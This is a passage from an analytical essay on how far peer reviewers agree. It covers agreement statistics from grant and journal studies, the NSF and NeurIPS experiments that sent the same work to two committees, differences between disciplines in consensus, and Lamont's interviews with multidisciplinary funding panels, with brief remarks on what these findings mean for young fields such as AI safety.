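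The same reviewers look much closer when their scores are compared in points. Pairs gave identical scores 40 to 48 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion, and most of the other pairs differed by one point on a six-point scale. But reviewers rarely gave any score except 4, 5 or 6, so many near matches would occur by chance. The journal did not define the points on its scale, and some reviewers may have read an earlier review before scoring.

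To find out why reviewers disagreed about rigour, Thelwall and Hołyst read the reviews of 57 papers on which the scores differed by at least two points. In 49 cases the harsher reviewer gave a recognisable reason. The most common were inadequate explanations (22 cases) and assumptions the reviewer considered invalid (19). Only three reviewers claimed that a result was wrong. A reader who knows the background can fill in a missing explanation, so many of the disputes over explanations may arise because some reviewers know the background better than others. Disputes over assumptions are closer to Cole's objection in the invented example, since a physicist who finds an approximation too crude may still accept every line of the derivation.

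Thelwall and Hołyst think the biggest single cause of disagreement is the lack of a common standard. Without guidance from the journal, one reviewer might compare a paper with Nobel Prize work and another with a good article in the journal. They point out that people who judge a whole set of papers agree much more. When nine judges rated the methods of the same 36 review articles in the health sciences, the ICC for overall quality was 0.71. But those judges also had narrow, widely accepted criteria, so it is unclear how much of their agreement came from judging a common set of papers.

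The Norwegian data count against the yardstick explanation. At the Foundation Dam, 49 people wrote 7,859 reviews, about 160 each, so they had plenty of other applications to compare with. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score for how harsh or lenient the reviewer usually was, average disagreement across the four funders fell by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications.

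Thelwall and Hołyst cite a study by Jirschitzka and colleagues (2017) of 145 submissions to an interdisciplinary conference, where the reviewers were a less unified group. The ICCs were 0.28 for novelty, 0.21 for relevance, 0.21 for soundness and 0.17 for significance. These are lower than the physics values, as one would expect if reviewers from different disciplines apply different standards. But the two venues also had different submissions, forms and reviewers, and any of these differences could produce a gap of this size.

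### A study that found no agreement

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement on their quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also gave different scores for the same number of strengths and weaknesses. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

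Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that the 25 applications were too similar, a problem they call restricted range. The NIH had funded all of them, so they came from roughly the top 18 per cent. The sample resembles Journal A, where an ICC of 0 meant only that the papers differed no more than the reviewers did. Erosheva and colleagues calculated the ICC for 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and got 0.34 for a single review and 0.61 for the average of three. For 72 applications to a smaller biomedical programme, the values were 0.37 and 0.64.

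They then removed the weaker applications step by step. The estimated ICC fell to zero in both sets of data once they kept less than about the top 70 per cent of applications. It also fell to zero when they kept only the weakest 40 to 45 per cent. They warned that with only two or three reviewers per application, the standard methods of estimation can return exactly zero even when reviewers agree slightly.

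The reply is a convincing warning against reading an ICC of 0 as proof that review is arbitrary, but its demonstration probably exaggerates how much a restricted range lowers the ICC. Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by the same scores they then used to calculate the ICC. Selecting applications with similar average scores almost guarantees a small MSBP. In the study by Pier and colleagues, by contrast, earlier reviewers had selected the applications and new reviewers scored them.

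As a rough calculation, assume that quality is normally distributed across all applications and that a single review has a reliability of 0.34. If three earlier reviewers choose the top 18 per cent by average score, the variance of quality among the chosen applications falls to about 52 per cent of its original value, and the reliability of a new review falls to about 0.21. If the earlier reviewers had chosen without error, it would fall to about 0.10. Pier and colleagues estimated it at 0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Restricted range could therefore explain the whole result only if the NIH selects applications considerably better than three independent reviewers would, or if the sample of 25 was unlucky. Both are possible, since NIH panels discuss applications and some of the 25 had won funding only after revision.

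Low agreement also matters to applicants even when a restricted range explains it. A funder with little money has to choose among good applications, and for that decision the ICC within the top group matters more than the ICC for the whole pool. Erosheva and colleagues partly accept this. They note that the NIH asks its reviewers to rate applications on a scale covering everything it receives. They suggest that reviewers might distinguish better among strong applications if they had only that task, though nobody has yet shown this.

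Grant data also show that the level of agreement depends heavily on how it is measured. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers placed 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best. Yet their scores were further apart on the poorer applications. On a scale where 1 is best, scores of 3 and 4 would both rule out funding, while scores of 1 and 2 could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

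### Measuring consensus without using reviews

Testing whether reviewers agree less in fields with less consensus requires a measure of consensus that does not come from peer review. Two groups have tried to derive such a measure from published papers.

Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, used the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles in eight disciplines. They reasoned that a discipline with a paradigm concentrates on a few questions and methods, and so uses a few words very often. If pw is the share of all the words in a discipline's text that are the word w, and V is the number of different words, their measure is:

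consensus = 1 − [−Σ pw log(pw)] / log(V)

The part in square brackets is the entropy, which is highest when every word is equally common. A discipline that used only four words, all equally often, would score 0. If one word made up 85 per cent of the text and the others 5 per cent each, the discipline would score about 0.58.

Physics and the other natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences, and economics and psychology scored higher than sociology and political science. A second measure, based on how stable a discipline's most common words are over time, gave a similar order, though economics ranked above biology. A third measure, based on how quickly words drop out of use, also separated the natural sciences from the social sciences, but chemistry and biology ranked above physics.

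Sample size may explain part of this ranking. Evans and colleagues had over five million words of physics and about 237,000 of political science. A longer text contains more rare words, which increase V but add little to the entropy, so the score tends to rise with length. The disciplines with the most text also scored highest, with small exceptions. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples of each discipline, but that would not remove the problem if physics still had the most text.

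Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, used features that depend less on vocabulary, such as a paper's length, its number of authors, the age of its references and how often two papers cited the same work. Their sample was nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines, all published at the start of 2012. They based the choice of length on Kuhn's description of early optics, in which authors who could not assume shared foundations had to lay them out again.

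On most features the biological sciences fell between the physical and the social sciences. Papers in the physical sciences shared many references with a few other papers, as if they clustered around well-defined problems, while those in the social sciences shared references more loosely. Fanelli and Glänzel concede that some of these features could be habits. For example, sociologists may write long papers because their teachers did. But it is unlikely that so many unrelated habits would produce the same order by chance, and the order matches the one that Evans and colleagues got from text. It is reasonable to accept that consensus is higher in physics than in sociology, even though neither group measured it directly.

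Rejection rates are an older and weaker indicator of agreement among reviewers. In 1971 the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton compared journals across disciplines and found that humanities and social science journals rejected most submissions, while physical science journals accepted most. More disagreement among reviewers in the humanities and social sciences could produce this pattern. Suppose an editor accepts a paper only when both reviewers approve, and each reviewer approves half the papers. The journal then accepts half of its submissions if the reviewers always agree, and a quarter if their verdicts are unrelated. But a journal with few pages must reject most papers however well its reviewers agree, so a high rejection rate does not by itself show that they disagree.

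### Does agreement fall as consensus falls?

Direct comparisons between disciplines are inconclusive. Bornmann and colleagues found no effect of discipline on agreement between journal reviewers, but they had only seven results from the natural sciences, compared with 23 from the social sciences. If reliability in the social sciences is about 0.33, their estimate is consistent with a reliability of about 0.19 to 0.45 in the natural sciences, so they could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

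Studies of single funders are larger and hold more of the procedure constant, but they contradict each other. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The ICC was 0.26 overall and higher in the humanities than in every other area except the technical sciences. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* gives the Austrian ICCs for average ratings as 0.38 to 0.55 across six research areas, or roughly 0.18 to 0.30 for a single review. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cite nearly equal reliabilities of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 for the sciences.

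In Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and the natural sciences. This order is expected from the consensus measures, but the gap was only 0.07 points on the seven-point scale, about 13 per cent of the average disagreement. The comparison relies almost entirely on one funder, the Research Council of Norway, so the gap may reflect how that council runs its humanities panels.

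The Austrian and Norwegian results can both be right, because Mutz and colleagues used the ICC, while Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far scores lay from an application's average. Suppose that in physics the quality of proposals has a variance of 1 and reviewers' disagreements have a variance of 2, while in history the variances are 2 and 4. The ICC is one third in both fields, although reviewers disagree more in history. If the quality of history proposals varied slightly more, history would have both more disagreement and a higher ICC.

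In a mature science, training and shared knowledge discourage people from submitting work that everyone would reject, so reviewers see a narrower range of quality. A young field may receive excellent papers together with confused ones from newcomers. Its reviewers could reach a high intraclass correlation (ICC) by agreeing that the confused papers are poor, while agreeing little about the rest. The high ICC would then be almost no evidence that the field has a standard for good work.

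### Cole's core and frontier

ICCs may be similar across disciplines because reviewers assess new research, rather than because the statistic is defective. In "The Hierarchy of the Sciences?" (1983), the sociologist Stephen Cole distinguished between a discipline's core and its research frontier. Evans and colleagues describe his core as a small number of theories that nearly everyone accepts as important, the kind of knowledge found in undergraduate textbooks. The frontier is new work that researchers have not yet accepted or discarded. Cole found a larger and firmer core in physics than in sociology. He found few differences between disciplines at the frontier, based on evidence that included citations and reviews of proposals to the US National Science Foundation.

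If Cole was right, physicists can agree almost completely about Newtonian mechanics and still disagree about a new paper on string theory, because the answer is not yet in their textbooks. Reviewers nearly always judge work at the frontier of their field. The *SciPost Physics* results fit this view well, since agreement was only about 0.4 even among theoretical physicists reviewing theoretical physics. Bornmann and colleagues also cite Cole to explain why discipline made no difference in their data.

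His distinction also helps reconcile the consensus measures with the studies of reviewers. Shared words and references probably largely reflect the core, because every paper in a discipline draws on it. Disciplines could therefore differ widely on these measures even if their reviewers disagree to about the same extent.

Fanelli and Glänzel are less persuaded, arguing that early studies, including those Cole relied on, compared too few disciplines and used small samples. They chose papers published at almost the same time to capture the research frontier, and still found a gradual order from physics to the social sciences. But references point to earlier work, so even a new paper's reference list mainly shows what its authors take as background, and physicists who share that background can still disagree about whether a new paper is good.

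A core may also help reviewers in ways that agreement statistics don't measure. It gives them grounds for rejecting a proposal that conflicts with well-established results, and it gives reviewers who disagree some common premises to argue from. Researchers in a field like AI safety can borrow parts of a core from statistics and computer science, but they have much less to draw on when deciding whether an experiment on today's language models is evidence about more capable systems.

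None of these studies compares a mature field with one that lacks a paradigm. Sociology has competing schools, but it also has departments, textbooks and training in methods, so it may be less like AI safety and consciousness science than the word "pre-paradigmatic" suggests. Disciplines are also very broad. A divided discipline could have a higher ICC than a united one if its editors send each paper to two members of the same school, while editors in the united discipline choose reviewers with different expertise.

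A more informative study would send the same papers to pairs of reviewers from one school of thought and to pairs from two schools, all using the same form and scale. It would report the distance between each pair's scores as well as the ICC. If mixed pairs disagreed much more than pairs from one school, the difference would be an estimate of how much disagreement the lack of a shared standard adds. If they disagreed about equally, most of the disagreement would have to come from something that reviewers in settled fields also face.

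## Experiments that send the same work to a second committee

Agreement between individual reviewers is only part of the process, because someone also weighs several reviewers' reports before a submission is accepted or rejected. A few organisations have put the same work through most or all of this process twice to see how much the decision depends on who reviews it.

### 150 proposals to the National Science Foundation

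Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Science* in 1981. They took 150 recent proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 50 each in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of the proposals in each field. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences sent all 150 to new reviewers, about four per proposal.

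*Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) explains how the three researchers inferred a second funding decision, since nobody had made one. They ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by the NSF reviewers' average scores and once by the new reviewers', and counted a reversal when a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. About 25 per cent of the proposals were reversed. Random scores would have reversed 50 per cent, so kappa is about 0.5. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw", the phrase Lee quotes.

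The three fields gave similar results. The first row below comes from Harnad and the others from Cicchetti, who calculated the reliability of a single review:

| | Chemical dynamics | Economics | Solid-state physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between NSF and new average scores | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reliability of one NSF review | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Reliability of one new review | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
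| Reliability of one new review, applicants' names removed | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Physicists agreed no better than economists. *Refereeing and Peer Review* (Garfield, 1993) calls this one of the study's most surprising results. But with 50 proposals, a correlation near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between fields. The low figure for anonymous proposals in chemical dynamics is also hard to interpret because, according to Jonathan Cole, removing every clue to the applicant's identity made a proposal almost unreadable.

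Harnad accepted the data but thought that words such as "reversal" and "lottery" exaggerated them. A proposal that crossed the midpoint of a ranking had not necessarily lost a grant, because NSF staff had not chosen from a sample in which exactly half the proposals would win. By his reckoning, the three programmes funded 36 to 41 per cent of new proposals in 1975, although the Coles put the NSF's usual rate close to 50 per cent. The staff also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they had the advice of a panel, which the second review did not reproduce.

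He also argued that the count of reversals adds no information beyond the correlations, and a short calculation supports him. If the two sets of average scores are normally distributed and correlate at r, the share of proposals that move between the top and bottom halves of the ranking is arccos(r)/π. For correlations of 0.60 to 0.66, this gives 27 to 30 per cent. The correlations follow from how much reviewers of the same proposal disagreed. In solid-state physics, a single review had a reliability of about 0.33, so the averages of two sets of four reviews should correlate at about 0.66, and the observed correlation was 0.62. With twelve reviewers on each side, the correlation would rise to about 0.86 and reversals would fall to about 17 per cent.

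Harnad is right that the correlation and the chance of crossing the funding line express the same finding in different units, but an applicant has good reason to care more about the chance. He also complains that the article treated disagreement as if it were randomness. That applies less to the Coles' wider views, since Garfield quotes Jonathan Cole as saying that reviewers disagreed "on rational grounds", such as the priority they gave to a subject or their assessment of its methods.

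### Two committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran a more complete test because both of its committees made decisions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They selected about 10 per cent of the 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers into two groups at random. They split the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews, by hand so that each group had the necessary expertise. Both committees reviewed every selected paper, and the authors replied to each committee separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did. Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25 per cent of papers and Lawrence guessed 20 per cent.

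By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, and many researchers complained that reviews had become noisier, so Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with more papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each selected paper, then randomly divided these chairs and reviewers between two copies of it. The area chairs had known which papers were duplicates in 2014, but in 2021 the organisers told nobody on the committees.

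| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Split expected by chance | 39% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2014 the committees accepted papers in 87 of 332 decisions, or 26.2 per cent. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.262 × 0.738, or about 39 per cent, of them. The actual committees disagreed on 25.9 per cent, which gives a kappa of 1 − 0.259/0.387, or about 0.33. In 2021 they accepted papers in 401 of 1,764 decisions, and kappa was 0.34. The committees did clearly better than chance in both years, but they disagreed only about a third less often than chance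 would predict.

Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and this finding drew the most attention. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters. In 2021 the two committees' average final scores correlated at 0.59. If the scores were normally distributed and each committee accepted its top 22.7 per cent, each would reject about 49 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. A moderate correlation and a low acceptance rate are therefore enough to explain the result. The correlations in the NSF study were about the same, so these machine learning committees were not obviously less consistent than reviewers in physics and chemistry in the 1970s.

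Three features of the experiments affect the numbers. The 2021 figures count the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent of the 764 papers that received two decisions, and kappa is 0.31. Some authors also replied carefully only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, and committees accepted duplicated papers somewhat less often than other papers (22.7 against 25.8 per cent). The 2014 sample was small, so although Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that growth had made decisions noisier, kappa could have changed by nearly 0.2 in either direction without being detected.

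### Why the committees split

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of the disagreement came from individual opinion. They treated each score as the sum of a part shared by all the paper's reviewers (variance 1.28), a part that reflects how generous the reviewer usually is (0.24), and a part that reflects the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper (1.27). After they corrected for generosity, individual opinion made up about half of the remaining variance.

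They compared this with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores and found it consistent, since 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) is 0.50. But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. With three reviewers on each committee, the model predicts 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. Reviewers apparently agreed more with their own committee than with the other one, perhaps because they had discussed the paper and moved closer together. If so, individual opinion accounts for more than half of the variation in scores.

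In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48 per cent of the answers, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 per cent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7 per cent they preferred the other committee's. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a weak acceptance as consistent with a rejection, and a near-miss rejection as consistent with an ordinary acceptance, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0 to 16.0 per cent.

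Some splits arose because one committee made a plain mistake, such as missing an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other noticed. In others, experts disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how serious its limitations were. Beygelzimer and colleagues could not estimate how common each kind of split was, because both committees replied for only 18 papers. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. Nobody on either committee seems to have thought these papers borderline, but a single overlooked error could have produced some of the splits.

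Co-authors also disagree about the value of their papers, even though they know them far better than any reviewer does. In a parallel survey, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together. Any two co-authors disagreed on which of two papers was better about a third of the time, whereas random answers would have produced disagreement half the time. More careful reading would probably not remove this kind of disagreement.

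Reviewers agreed even less about which papers needed an ethics review, where the conference had not made clear what they should look for. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. If they are right, this is a small example of a missing standard leading to inconsistent decisions, even within an established conference.

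### The effect of stricter selection

The 2021 results suggest that a conference would become less reliable if it accepted only outstanding papers. NeurIPS gives its best papers a talk or a "spotlight". The two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for these honours and agreed on only three, for a kappa of about 0.08. If the committees had dropped the weaker acceptances and taken about 16 per cent of papers, kappa would have been about 0.25. Adding the near misses to the papers actually accepted, for a rate of 34 per cent, would have left kappa at about 0.35.

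The higher bar itself explains part of this pattern. Fewer papers clear a high bar by a wide margin, so a small change in score moves a larger share of them across it. With the observed correlation of 0.59, a normal model predicts that kappa falls from 0.37 at the actual acceptance rate to 0.23 at the rate for talks and spotlights. The observed fall was steeper, perhaps because the chairs also considered how many people would find a paper interesting, but its exact size is very uncertain because it rests on three shared papers.

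In his reply to Cicchetti, Stephen Cole argued from similar evidence that if physicists and sociologists disagree about equally often, then physics journals publish many papers that physicists consider unimportant, while sociology journals reject many that sociologists would find useful. He preferred the physicists' policy because it lets readers, rather than two or three reviewers, decide which papers to ignore. A young field could adopt this policy for its journals and conferences if it has the space, but a funder with a fixed budget cannot.

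### An estimate for ICLR

Repeating the review of hundreds of papers takes a lot of work, so Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tried to estimate the result of doing so from ordinary reviews. Huang used 134,912 ICLR reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. ICLR is another large machine learning conference, and it publishes its scores and decisions.

Huang first used the spread of scores within and between papers to separate a paper's quality, meaning whatever its reviewers agreed on, from differences between reviewers. Quality accounted for 38 to 58 per cent of the variance, depending on the year. Huang then used a second model to estimate how the conference turned a paper's scores into a decision. Finally, Huang simulated two sets of reviewers for each paper and counted how often they produced different decisions.

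The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers. This is probably an underestimate, because ICLR publishes only the scores that reviewers gave after discussion, and the model counts any agreement reached in discussion as evidence of quality. With four reviewers on each committee, the method gave a disagreement rate of 21.9 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent among the NeurIPS 2021 papers that received decisions.

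Huang found no robust trend in disagreement, although annual submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. When Huang used each paper's actual number of reviewers, disagreement rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, well within the range of chance. With two reviewers per paper in every year, it rose by 0.62 points a year, but about two thirds of this rise disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers. Authors tend to withdraw papers that are likely to fail. As more authors do so, the remaining papers are harder to separate, and committees will disagree on more of them even if reviewers are no less consistent.

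### Which committee was right

These experiments measure how much a decision depends on who reviews, but they do not show which committee made the better decision. The NeurIPS 2021 chairs could judge some of the papers on which the committees split, because they looked for hard-to-fix errors in a major result. They rejected four papers on those grounds after one committee had accepted them. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two more papers, and the conference eventually accepted both. For nearly all the other split papers, the comparison gave no reason to think that either committee had made a decisive error.

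Agreement between the committees would not have shown that their decisions were good either, since both could make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence see some benefit in inconsistent mistakes, because a consistent one could exclude the same kind of paper every time. To test the quality of the decisions, they used later citations as outside evidence, though citations are an imperfect measure.

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments and concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. This may well be correct, but the 2021 NeurIPS figures do not support it. The second committee accepted 14.9 per cent of the papers that the first had rejected and rejected 50.6 per cent of those the first had accepted, whereas random committees would have produced 22.7 and 77.3 per cent. Both observed figures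 are about 34 per cent lower than chance, so the difference between them disappears after correcting for chance, as Demorest also found for journal reviewers.

The design has a further weakness for fields without a shared standard, because both committees come from the same pool of reviewers. Suppose that 90 per cent of the pool belongs to one school and 10 per cent to another, that reviewers approve only work from their own school, and that committees of three decide by majority. A committee will approve a paper from the smaller school only 2.8 per cent of the time. Two committees will disagree on about 5 per cent of such papers and both reject nearly all the rest, so the process will look very consistent.

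### Equal scores, different decisions

Comparing research topics can reveal some differences that a second committee from the same pool would miss. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Different topics have only partly overlapping reviewers. The researchers compared papers from different topics that had nearly the same average score. At a score near 5, the acceptance rate averaged 52.6 per cent in the five most favoured topics and 6.6 per cent in the five least favoured.

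Those figures come from the extremes of 55 topics, and picking extremes produces a gap even when no real difference exists. If every topic had the same true acceptance rate of 29.6 per cent and about 80 papers near that score, the top five would average roughly 38 per cent and the bottom five 21 per cent by chance. The comparison also combines six years, over which the chance of acceptance at a given score changed. In the 14 broad areas that Xu and colleagues could follow for three years, the score that gave a paper an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points. Topics with many recent papers may therefore look favoured because a paper scoring 5 was more likely to be accepted in later years.

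The typical gap is much smaller. In 2026 alone, the median difference between two topics at a score near 5 was 6.18 percentage points. Sampling error inflates even this number, because chance alone would produce a median gap of about 5 points with about 80 papers per topic. A joint test by Xu and colleagues gives better evidence for a real effect. Topic still helped to predict acceptance after they accounted for score and year (p = 0.018 in the version that allows for papers with several topics). Topic probably affects acceptance, but the effect is small for most pairs of topics.

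One possible explanation is local standards, meaning that area chairs demand more of a paper on one topic than of an equally good paper on another. But reviewers on one topic might give lower scores to equally good papers, so an area chair who accepts their 5s and rejects another group's 5s could be applying the same standard to both. Area chairs may also learn something from the written reviews that the scores omit. Two other explanations are that stricter topics have more expert reviewers or that they received an influx of weak papers. Xu and colleagues found no sign that stricter topics had more confident reviewers, or that acceptance fell most in the areas that grew fastest. These results count against simple versions of those two explanations, but they do not show which explanation is correct.

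Xu and colleagues want conferences to publish acceptance rates by topic and score and to write down each area's criteria. Jha and colleagues advise giving different areas of alignment separate reviewers, and conferences that did so would need something similar. Otherwise, an area chair would have no basis for treating a 5 from reviewers concerned with Task Reliability as equal to a 5 from reviewers concerned with Takeover Avoidance.

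## What panels do when their members hold different standards

Reviewers from two areas of a conference may never meet, so nobody has to explain how a 5 from one group compares with a 5 from the other. Members of a multidisciplinary funding panel have to compare their standards, because a historian, an economist and a literary scholar must together choose the winners from a few dozen proposals in a day or two.

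Michèle Lamont, a sociologist at Harvard, studied twelve such panels over two years for her book *How Professors Think* (2009). The panels served five American competitions that fund research in the social sciences and humanities. The study included 66 interviews with 49 panellists, some of whom served in both years, and 15 with the programme officers and chairs who ran the meetings (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, *Fairness as Appropriateness*, 2009). Most interviews took place within a few weeks of the decisions. Panellists described what they had argued about particular proposals and how their colleagues had replied. Because funders keep deliberations confidential, the researchers observed only three panels, so most of the evidence is what panellists said about their own conduct.

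The funders left the standards largely to the panels. Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard (2004), in *What is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?*, found that the funders' guidelines named criteria such as significance and feasibility without defining or weighting them. The guidelines for only one of the five competitions mentioned originality, yet it mattered to almost every reviewer.

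### Evaluative cultures

Lamont calls a discipline's habits and beliefs about excellence its evaluative culture. She describes six, and those of history and economics come close to consensus for different reasons. Lamont writes in *How Do Historians Think?* that historians do not share a theory but agree on what good craftsmanship is, above all careful work in archives. Economists share a commitment to mathematical formalism.

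English and philosophy did badly with outsiders. According to *Rate Your Professors*, n+1's review of the book, English seemed too open and philosophy too closed. English scholars proposed work on subjects such as sixteenth-century bookbinding and reality television. Panellists from other disciplines faulted them for not using those disciplines' methods, and the English scholars struggled to name a method of their own. Philosophers trusted their methods but could not make the results clear to others. In an interview quoted in Harry's *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (2009), Lamont says that programme officers regard philosophy as a "problem discipline", and that philosophers do not think anyone else is qualified to judge their work.

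Some of these portraits rest on more evidence than others. The 49 panellists included 14 historians and seven English scholars, but only two economists and two philosophers, so the account of economics relies heavily on what academics in general believe about it. n+1 also objects that English scholars talk about division but agree in practice, for instance when they grade students' work. If so, English scholars share an unwritten standard of the kind Kuhn described, which would fit the relatively high agreement among humanities reviewers in the Austrian grant data.

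History is the more encouraging example for a young field, because historians reached consensus on craft without settling their theoretical disputes. AI safety researchers who disagree about what alignment is might still agree on what makes an experiment careful. That would help reviewers judge how well someone had done the work, though not whether the question was worth studying.

### The working rules

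Panellists described a set of customary rules that no funder had written down. Four of them do most to make a decision possible:

1. Panellists defer to whoever knows the proposal's topic best. Those who know little about it usually keep quiet.
2. They judge a proposal by the standards of the applicant's own discipline, which Mallard and colleagues call "cognitive contextualization".
3. They set aside personal taste and self-interest, and do not vote for their own students or against their rivals.
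4. They avoid open alliances, in which two members visibly support each other's favourites.

Panellists break these rules. n+1 mentions strategic voting, and a panellist who rejected a proposal about Viagra because she was sick of hearing about male sexuality. Programme officers try to prevent trouble by choosing members who can work with several definitions of excellence. They also begin with the proposals that everyone ranked high or low, so that members trust each other before they reach the difficult middle group.

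One political scientist proposed a very anthropological project. An anthropologist on the panel told the researchers that she would have marked it lower if an anthropologist had written it, because there was too little fieldwork. She rated it highly because the amount was enormous for a political scientist. Other panellists' accounts suggest that in such a discussion, a political scientist can say whether the question matters in that discipline, a literary scholar with no view on either point stays silent, and someone who simply finds the topic dull is supposed to keep that private. The panel ends up with a proposal that is "strong for political science" and can compare it with one that is "strong for history" without having to decide how many months of fieldwork are worth one good archive.

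The panel now judges each proposal by its standing within its discipline instead of on a common scale. This lets the panel reach a decision, but it still has to compare disciplines. If historians call a third of their field's proposals strong and philosophers call a tenth of theirs strong, history will win more awards even if the two sets of proposals are equally good.

Deference also reduces the number of people who judge each proposal for themselves. Suppose a single judgement has a reliability of 0.34, as in the larger set of NIH applications. Five independent judgements then have a combined reliability of 0.72, but if three of the five panellists defer, this falls to 0.51. The loss may be acceptable when the three know nothing about the topic, but it is harder to justify when they have relevant doubts and keep quiet out of courtesy.

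Panellists often seem to have stayed silent about work outside their expertise. Mallard and colleagues sorted panellists' remarks into four "epistemological styles". Panellists using the comprehensive style valued close attention to the detail of a case, while those using the positivist style wanted hypotheses that evidence could refute. The constructivist style favoured researchers who reflect on their own identity and politics, and the utilitarian style favoured tested answers to practical problems. In their interviews, 31 of the 49 panellists used only one style. The interviews did not cover every proposal, so some of the 31 may have been more flexible than they appeared. But Mallard and colleagues partly attribute the pattern to panellists abstaining where they did not feel competent, which is different from judging by another discipline's standard.

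The panels also had more common ground than their mix of disciplines suggests. The comprehensive style appeared in 38 of the 49 panellists' accounts, including most of the social scientists'. Only the positivist style divided the disciplines sharply. Eleven of the 21 social scientists used it, but none of the 14 humanists did. Some of the success that panellists credited to their rules may have come from the overlap in their styles.

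### Three proposals that caused a row

Mallard and colleagues found three cases in which the rules broke down. In one, a geographer had promised to "measure" a change. An economist objected that the proposal contained no method for measuring anything, and said he was only holding the applicant to her own standards. A historian replied that the geographer meant a qualitative assessment and that the economist was imposing his discipline on hers. The panel had about seven minutes for the proposal and funded it without reaching a consensus, partly because the historian argued that funding it was better than letting the quarrel get worse.

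Both men appealed to the second rule. Panellists can agree to judge applicants by the applicants' own standards and still disagree about what those standards are. Cole's objection to the word "mechanism" is of the same kind, and Ito could answer, as the historian did, that the authors meant something less demanding by it.

Another dispute was about who counted as the expert. A political theorist defended a philosophy proposal against an anthropologist, a historian and a scholar of Romance literatures. One opponent said she normally deferred to specialists, but that this applicant was working outside his field and in hers. The programme officer had to call a vote, which panels try to avoid. The theorist thought the panel had decided wrongly.

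The third argument began when a political scientist called a proposal ideological, while some colleagues regarded political commitment as a strength. The chair asked two panellists who had not yet read the proposal for their opinions. Both disliked it, and the historian who had supported it gave way. With two different readers, the argument might have ended the other way.

### Panels in Finland and elsewhere

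Lamont and Katri Huutoniemi compared the American panels with four panels at the Academy of Finland, which covered social sciences, environment and society, environmental sciences and environmental ecology. *How Quality Is Recognized by Peer Review Panels* (Lamont and Guetzkow, 2016) summarises the results. Members of single-discipline panels deferred to each other less because several of them could claim expertise on the same proposal, which also made it harder for each to persuade the others when they disagreed.

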